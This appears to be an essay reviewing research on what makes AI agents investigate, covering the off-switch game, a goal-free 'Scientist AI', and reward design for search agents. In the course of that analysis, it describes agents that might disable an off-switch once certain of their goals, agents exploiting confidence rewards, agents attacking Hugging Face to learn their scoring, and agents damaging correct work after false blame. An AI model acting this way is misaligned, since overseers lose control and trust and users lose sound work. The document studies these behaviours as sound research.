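Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to an overseer who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting alone or switching off. Deferring is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad for her. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value, since the overseer's choice in effect tells the agent whether the action is good for her.

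Now suppose she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. Deferring yields 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. An agent that learned U and could then act without her would still get 0.5, so learning is worth 0.1. If the agent must always get her approval, it can use what it learns only to withdraw bad proposals. It then gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and learning is worth 0.05.

| Overseer's error rate | Payoff from deferring | Value of learning if the agent may act without approval | Value of learning if it needs approval |
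|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The game has no cost of learning. If learning cost p², as in the running example, an agent free to act alone would search only until p = 0.05 with an overseer who errs 10% of the time. With an overseer who did no better than chance, the agent would search until p = 0.25, as the like-minded agent does. A more reliable overseer gives the agent less reason to learn, even though the agent cares about the outcome as much as before.

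In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the overseer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. By their formula, an overseer who errs 10% of the time when U is +1 or −1 would err only about 1.2% of the time when U is +2 or −2. Learning U would then be worth about 0.024 to an agent that could act alone, a quarter of its value when U is +1 or −1. This pattern is more plausible for mistakes caused by carelessness than for those caused by missing facts, because an overseer who doesn't know what a plant discharges will not find out just because the decision is important.

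### Facts only the agent can find

The overseer in the off-switch game already knows everything that matters. An EPA official supervising an AI agent would know what she wanted a rule to achieve, but she might not know how well the equipment required by the rule would work.

Suppose the value of requiring new equipment is the sum of two numbers. The official knows the first, which is +1 or −1 depending on how she weighs the plants' costs against cleaner water. Only the agent can find out the second, which is +2 or −2 depending on how well the equipment works. All four combinations are equally likely.

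If the agent defers without investigating, the official approves the equipment whenever her own number is +1, for an average of 0.5. If the agent finds out how well the equipment works and tells her, she approves it whenever it works, and the average rises to 1. The finding is worth 0.5 to the agent, so with a search cost of p², it searches until p = 0.25. Learning how she weighs costs against water would be worth nothing, because her decision already reflects that.

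An agent that defers in this way has as much reason to investigate the equipment as an agent that decides for itself has to investigate the plants in the running example. This holds only if she uses what the agent finds. If she ignored its report, and it could only withdraw proposals for equipment that didn't work, the finding would be worth 0.25 and the agent's effort would halve.

### When learning weakens deference

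Learning can also give an agent a reason to stop deferring. Suppose an agent has learned that U is +1, and its overseer errs 10% of the time. Waiting for her approval gives it 0.9 on average, while acting without her gives it 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent certain of U will defer only to an overseer who always chooses correctly. They acknowledge that their model makes the overseer the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it could and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the overseer has limited rationality, the agent will leave the switch alone only if it remains uncertain.

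A designer could keep the agent deferential by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but this reduces the agent's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an agent that treats its observations of the overseer's wishes as noisier than they are has a stronger incentive to defer, but produces less value than one whose uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain will defer but be too inefficient to be useful.

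Overestimating the noise in evidence can also weaken an agent's motive to collect it. In the running example, an agent that believed a signal's noise had variance 9 instead of 1 would expect the signal to reduce its uncertainty only from 1 to 0.9. The signal would be worth 0.1 to the agent instead of 0.5, so the agent would search until p = 0.05 instead of 0.25.

An agent could also defer to people even when it is well informed. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but, once told to drop it, prefers dropping it to keeping it. An agent with preferences like these could care about its task, learn all it could, and still stop when asked. Training that preference reliably is the difficult part. Thorstad thinks arguments that shutdown is hard to ensure when a catastrophe threatens rest on the unproven assumption that agents will care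 little about human wishes. If he is right, developers may not need to accept the performance losses that come with neutrality.

### Knowledge without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system with no goals in the world. This "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. If asked whether a plant's discharges were harmful, it would give a probability and an explanation but take no action.

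Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. Their design keeps intelligence, eliminates goals and sharply limits the ability to act. They remove goals because of the danger of losing control of AI agents, not because of the effect on expertise. They argue that an agent with almost any goal would find it useful to preserve itself and to gain more knowledge of its environment and control over it. On this view, a stake encourages learning, but it also encourages more dangerous behavior.

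The Scientist AI has a training objective instead of a goal, and the single best solution to that objective is the correct probability, given the data and the theories. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a classifier, a system that sorts items into categories. They do not count it as pursuing a goal if its training rewards the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right category, but they say it has a preference if the training gives one category twice the weight of another. Training without such unequal weights resembles paying a forecaster by the logarithmic rule.

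More computing power would bring the system's answers closer to the best estimate from its data, but it would not supply missing data, such as samples from a plant that nobody had visited. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system's predictions to design experiments. For example, an official could ask how much each of several tests is expected to reduce uncertainty about the right limit, then order the most informative one. The official would provide the motive to investigate, and her agency would pay for the tests.

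This could also help with questions nobody thinks to ask. If fish were dying downstream and metals could not explain it, the world model might generate a theory involving an unknown solvent. Someone who asked only for the most informative test could then learn that solvents were worth testing for.

It would be more convenient to let the system order the tests, read the results and choose the next ones. But Bengio and colleagues warn that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, acting on its answers and telling it what happened. An automated investigation of the plants would work in much the same way, though with a narrower aim. As a safeguard, they propose having a Scientist AI estimate the risk of each question or answer and block those that are too dangerous. The design is a research plan, and it is not yet known how much expertise it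 would lose by leaving investigations to people.

### Explaining the reasons for a rule

Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, describes a different approach in *Claude's constitution*, a document about the values and behavior it wants Claude to have. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the document's principles during training to critique and revise its own answers. A spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behavior, and that to show good judgment in new situations they must apply broad principles and not "mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic adds in *Claude's new constitution* that explaining its intentions and reasons makes training more likely to produce good values.

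These reasons concern judgment and values, not whether a model will work to acquire expertise. They do bear on the difference between carrying out an instruction as given and serving its purpose, since an agent needs the facts to serve the purpose. But an agent can understand a purpose without caring about it. An official may know that Congress wants clean rivers and still have no reason to visit a plant, unless she wants clean rivers too, wants Congress to get what it wants, or gains something else from the trip.

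## What makes trained language models look for information

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text before anyone asks it about wastewater, so it starts with far more expertise than a new official does. The first of the five premises, that the agent has to acquire the expertise it needs, is therefore only partly true of a model. The second and third premises are also less clearly true. A model does not get tired or have other work it would rather do, so it is unclear what it gives up by learning or what would have to make up for the loss.

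### Stored and gathered expertise

A model that can list the usual ways to remove nitrogen from a poultry plant's wastewater learned them from its training data. It did not choose to learn them, and its developer bore the cost. If later training made the model indifferent to wastewater limits, it could still list the methods. The argument about incentives can apply only to information the model gathers on the job, such as what one plant discharged last month, which it has to find by searching documents, running a test or asking someone.

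A model may answer without searching because it makes no effort or because it has already learned the answer. To separate these cases, *SearchArt* (2026), a method for training models to search, has a model answer each question several times without search tools and keeps the question in the training set only if every attempt fails. With four attempts, a question that the model gets right from memory 30% of the time still has a 24% chance of staying in.

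### What a search costs a model

Many search agents learn by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a formula scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In one system, Search-R1, the score depends only on whether the answer matches the correct one, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025). This scoring doesn't penalize searching, and *LightSearcher* (2025) reports that models trained for accuracy with search tools tend to search too much.

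Developers therefore add penalties. MMSearch-R1, a model that answers questions about images, has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it uses any tool. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time from memory. Searching increases its average reward only if it raises its accuracy above 0.6/0.9, or about 67%. If searching raised its accuracy to 65%, the model would give more right answers but receive a lower average reward.

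*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested this penalty and concluded that it can make a model "tool-shy", searching too little when a question needs outside knowledge. Under another reward in the same paper, the model searched on nearly every question. Rewarding the steps of the search as well as the answer worked better. The share of questions on which the model used a tool fell from 80.5% to 74.7% on an easier set and rose from 71.4% to 94.0% on a harder one.

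*SAAS* (2026) penalizes only searches that seem wasted. If the model can answer a question from memory, every search adds a penalty of α. If the question needs searching, only searches beyond the smallest number used in any correct attempt add this penalty. When it is unclear whether a question needs searching, there is no penalty. With α = 0.1, the penalty for five searches would be 0.5 on a question the model could answer from memory, but 0.3 on one that needed two searches.

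A reward can also encourage searching. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a reward of 0.9 for a fully correct answer and increases it by 0.5% for each tool call, up to 15%. Thirty calls therefore add 0.135. Wrong answers earn no bonus, so a model can't earn it by searching alone, but the bonus still rewards extra searches on a question the model has already solved. A separate penalty for repetition limits this.

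Some rewards favor quick answers without penalizing searches directly. *WebSeer* (2025) deducts points for long outputs and multiplies the reward by a discount for each answer the model submits. With a discount of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.9 on the first attempt and about 0.73 on the third. *Harness-1* (2026) deducts at most 0.02 for long searches, starting at 20 turns, and adds a bonus, weighted 0.15, for using different tools. The running example treats the cost of learning as a fact about the agent, but here the developer sets it, and it can be negative.

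After training, users can still limit an agent's effort with budgets and instructions. Unlike a penalty for each search, a budget stops the agent even when it would gain from continuing. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a small fixed budget of tool calls can cut off valid work on multi-step problems.

Instructions have less predictable effects. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), telling models to use tools "only if necessary" produced almost the same behavior as a neutral prompt. When prompts did reduce tool use, each avoided call lowered accuracy much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The effort setting that some developers offer may also have little effect. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that it hardly changed the length of two models' reasoning on arithmetic problems. The paper interprets the setting as an upper limit and attributes how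 models spread effort across problems mainly to training.

The number of tool calls is a poor measure of what a model learns. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), the strongest models thought for longer and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. A model may also make few calls because it cannot make them properly. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% when it had to reason before acting, because it kept describing tool calls that it never made.

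### Agents that stop too early

Agents often stop investigating when nothing visible prevents them from continuing. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent wrote down a hypothesis and a way to disprove it, said it was ready for the next instruction, and stopped after about 65 seconds without running any experiments. *InnovatorBench* (2025) describes an agent that abandoned a 10-hour training run to look for a faster method, although it had about 21 hours left.

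Agents can also commit to an option before comparing it with the others. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two partners did better work. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs they chose the worse partner.

Researchers have dealt with this by imposing outside rules that don't rely on the agent caring about the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) required agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) used a program that rejected reports it classified as premature and sent the agent back to work. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) set conditions in advance for what counted as enough evidence at each step.

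One view is that a trained language model has no private costs, so the argument about human experts does not apply to it. Suppose that searching costs c × p² in the running example instead of p². A like-minded agent then chooses p = θ/(4c), up to a maximum of 1. With a weak stake of θ = 0.04, it finds a signal 1% of the time if c = 1 and always finds one if c = 0.01. If learning costs a model almost nothing, a developer could remove nearly all of its stake without reducing its expertise. An agent with no stake and no cost would have no reason to search or to stop, so whether it searched would depend on its habits.

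The rival view is that training creates something that works like a penalty for looking for information. A model that lost reward for using tools during training may keep avoiding them when tool use no longer affects its reward. Rewards for quick answers could likewise leave a habit of stopping early. The agent that stopped after 65 seconds fits this account but does not confirm it, because nobody compared it with a similar agent trained under different rewards. The model that avoided tools in *ProMMSearchAgent* is better evidence, because that paper compared several rewards.

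*Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, instead blames "the absence of intrinsic drive". It says that models abandon an idea after one negative result, when a human researcher would suspect a bug. In the formula above, weak drive is a low θ and a habit of avoiding tools is a high c, and either lowers p. Abandoning ideas early could also have a cause that involves neither, because a model that doesn't know how often first experiments fail will underestimate what a second one could teach it.

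### Training models to investigate

Developers can reward investigation without giving a model any preference about policy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a model learned to ask users about unclear requests. A simulated user answered each question, and the reward depended on how much the answer improved the model's predictions. As training went on, the model increasingly asked questions that yielded a lot of information.

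Agents can also learn to weigh a question's benefit against its burden without extra training. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents ask a question only if they expected it to help the user more than it burdened them. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions were burdensome. Because the agent counts the user's whole gain as well as the burden, it avoids the like-minded official's tendency to search too little.

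In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), an agent explores its environment before it has a task, then receives a task along with its findings. No outcome is at stake while it explores, so the exploration must come from its instructions and training.

Models don't always learn much more by asking more questions. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025) gave models puzzles with missing information and let them ask for it over many rounds. Performance improved by 7.7% on average between rounds 5 and 10 but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. The paper suggests that the models struggled to combine the clues they had to form new questions.

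Training a model to state its confidence gives it a different reason to learn. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a model give an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². This combines a reward for being correct with the quadratic rule that Congress could use to score an official's forecast.

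A model that is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence earns p² on average. The table shows how much it would gain from an investigation that raised p by 30 percentage points.

| Chance of being right before | Chance of being right after | Gain if only correctness counts | Gain if confidence counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 35% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

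The combined reward gives the model more reason to investigate questions it can already answer fairly well and less reason to investigate ones it probably can't answer.

When Congress scores a forecast, it decides what the official must predict, but a language model chooses the answer that it then expresses confidence in. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) scores confidence with the logarithmic rule. If that were the only reward, a deliberately wrong answer given with almost no confidence would score as well as a right answer given with near certainty. The separate reward for correctness is meant to prevent this, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models trained on practical datasets exploited some combinations of the two rewards.

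A model with accurate confidence can also judge better when to search. Suppose an overconfident model thinks it is right 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, and a search would raise its accuracy to 95%. It expects to gain 5 percentage points when it would really gain 35. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats accurate initial estimates as key to deciding when more information is worth getting.

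Agents may also investigate how they are scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents seemed to attack the company Hugging Face mainly to understand how a test scored them, which suggests that agents learn what their reward depends on.

### Preferences and effort

These methods show that a model can investigate without a stake in policy, but not whether a stake would make it investigate more. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) came close to testing this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They inferred the preferences of seven models from each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, including concrete policy proposals. The resulting rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

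The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. They were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. For each task, a model produced one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low. Other models judged the two versions without knowing which was which.

| What the prompts compared | How often judges preferred the first version |
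|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. If the preferences acted like a stake, they did not raise effort enough for the judges to notice. The other comparisons show that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the difference. Describing harmful outcomes in the prompt made the writing worse, so the models did not simply ignore the consequences.

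However, the tasks gave the models nothing to investigate, and writing quality may depend on different things than search does. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, models' persistence depended on who would receive the money. Persistence is closer to what an investigator needs, but a model can persist at a task without learning anything new.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried to change models' motivation directly. They told five models, including GPT-4o, that a task was meaningless or that trying hard would make no difference. The models then wrote less and performed worse. Messages meant to motivate them, such as a promise of $1,000, had mixed effects on performance.

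Telling a model that its work is meaningless is similar to removing its stake, but the model may also read the message as permission to write less. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, an appeal for effort changed the quality of the work, but a preferred outcome did not. The messages Nahum and colleagues used may therefore work as instructions about effort.

### Agreeable models and evidence

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) provides more direct evidence about deference. Xiao and Yu gave agents questions about invented people and events, which no model could answer from memory. Each agent could search or open a document up to eight times in total. In one version of each question, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how much the suggestion lowered three rates, in percentage points.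 A negative number means the rate rose.

| Model | Correct answers | Search results included opposing evidence | Agent opened opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
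| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Both GPT models found much less evidence against the user's guess. Qwen3-Next still found most of it but opened less. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened almost as much as before but made more mistakes. Xiao and Yu detected no effect in the other three Claude models. A user's opinion can therefore reduce checking in some models, but the effect is not general.

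The GPT models may not have been trying to agree with the user. The search tool matched keywords, so an agent that searched for the suggested name would mostly get documents containing it. An agent might also reasonably treat the user's guess as evidence. As in the off-switch game, a model that expected the user to be right would have less reason to check.

Xiao and Yu then told the agents to search for evidence against their leading answer. This made Qwen3-Next open opposing evidence 22.5 points more often and raised its accuracy by 23 points. MiniMax M2.5 also opened opposing evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

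They also tested whether agents become attached to their own work. Most models were less likely to change strategy after a history of failed searches than after a history of irrelevant ones. Qwen3-Next changed strategy 87% of the time with the irrelevant history and 23.5% with the failed one. But telling a model that the earlier work was its own, and not another assistant's, made no detectable difference. The models' persistence therefore does not seem to come from feeling responsible for a failing plan, as it often does in people.

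Agents may also find evidence and then act against it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, had agents do or inherit correct work and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents could not check the accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that supported the work, so measuring only how much they read would have missed the failure.

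A model's own opinion can also misdirect its search. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing examples and being told whether each one fitted. The models mostly proposed examples that fitted their current guess, and models that did this more tended to find the rule less often. Prompts designed to help people consider alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The models had nobody to persuade, so the experiment does not show whether Che and Kartik's persuasion motive would affect them.

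Research on agreeable personalities usually measures the opinions they express, not whether they check claims. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models 275 characters to play and recorded whether each agreed with what users said. That doesn't show whether a character checked, because an agreeable one could agree without checking or check carefully and agree anyway.

### Isolating the effect of a stake

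None of these studies isolates the effect of a stake on how much a language model investigates, and perhaps no published study does. An experiment could isolate it by training several copies of one model to set wastewater limits for invented plants. Each copy would have the authority to set the limit and access to the same plant records and test results. The running example gives these predictions with θ or k equal to 1.

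| What training makes the copy want | Predicted probability of finding a signal |
|---|---|
| The right limit | 0.25 |
| A limit 0.5 tighter than the right one | 0.25 |
| Nothing about the limit | 0 |
| The exact limit the principal names | 0 |
| The limit an informed principal would want | 0.25 |

The exact numbers would not carry over to a real model, but their order might. Another copy of the model could advise a principal while expecting plants to pollute more than the principal expects. If a motive to persuade increases search in models, this copy should search hardest.

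Researchers would first have to confirm that training had produced the intended stakes. Asking the copies would not be enough, since *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences measured by questionnaire did not carry over to strategic games. Assigning motives by prompt might also fail. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models told to reach a particular conclusion did not reason as people with that motive do. Researchers could check better by giving every copy the same evidence and seeing what limit it set. They could then offer each copy the chance to correct a wrong limit by giving up points on another task, which an indifferent copy should refuse.

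The main measure should be how much each copy reduced its uncertainty about the right limit, with the number of searches reported separately. Hiding an unexpected solvent in some plants' records would also show which copies find it without being asked. Final accuracy matters too, because an agent can find evidence and then ignore it.

Several controls would rule out other explanations:

- Every copy should receive the same amount of training and identical instructions about effort, and one copy should receive unrelated training of the same length.
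- The copies should choose tests from a list, in random order, so that the wording of a search cannot determine what they find.
- Researchers should count failed tool calls separately from decisions not to search.
- The user should suggest a correct answer in some runs, a wrong one in others and none in the rest. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) similarly varies what the user reveals separately from the character that the model plays.

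If the copy with a preference for the right limit found a signal on 25% of questions and the indifferent copy found one on 15%, testing each copy on about 250 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers should also vary whether searches use up a budget that the copy needs for another scored task. They would do so in half the runs and not in the other half. If searching is no burden to models in itself, the indifferent copy should search less than the others mainly when searches use up the budget. If training has made searching something like a burden, the indifferent copy should search less even when the budget is unaffected. If it searched as hard as the others in both cases, habits or instructions would be producing the effort that the third premise attributes to a stake.
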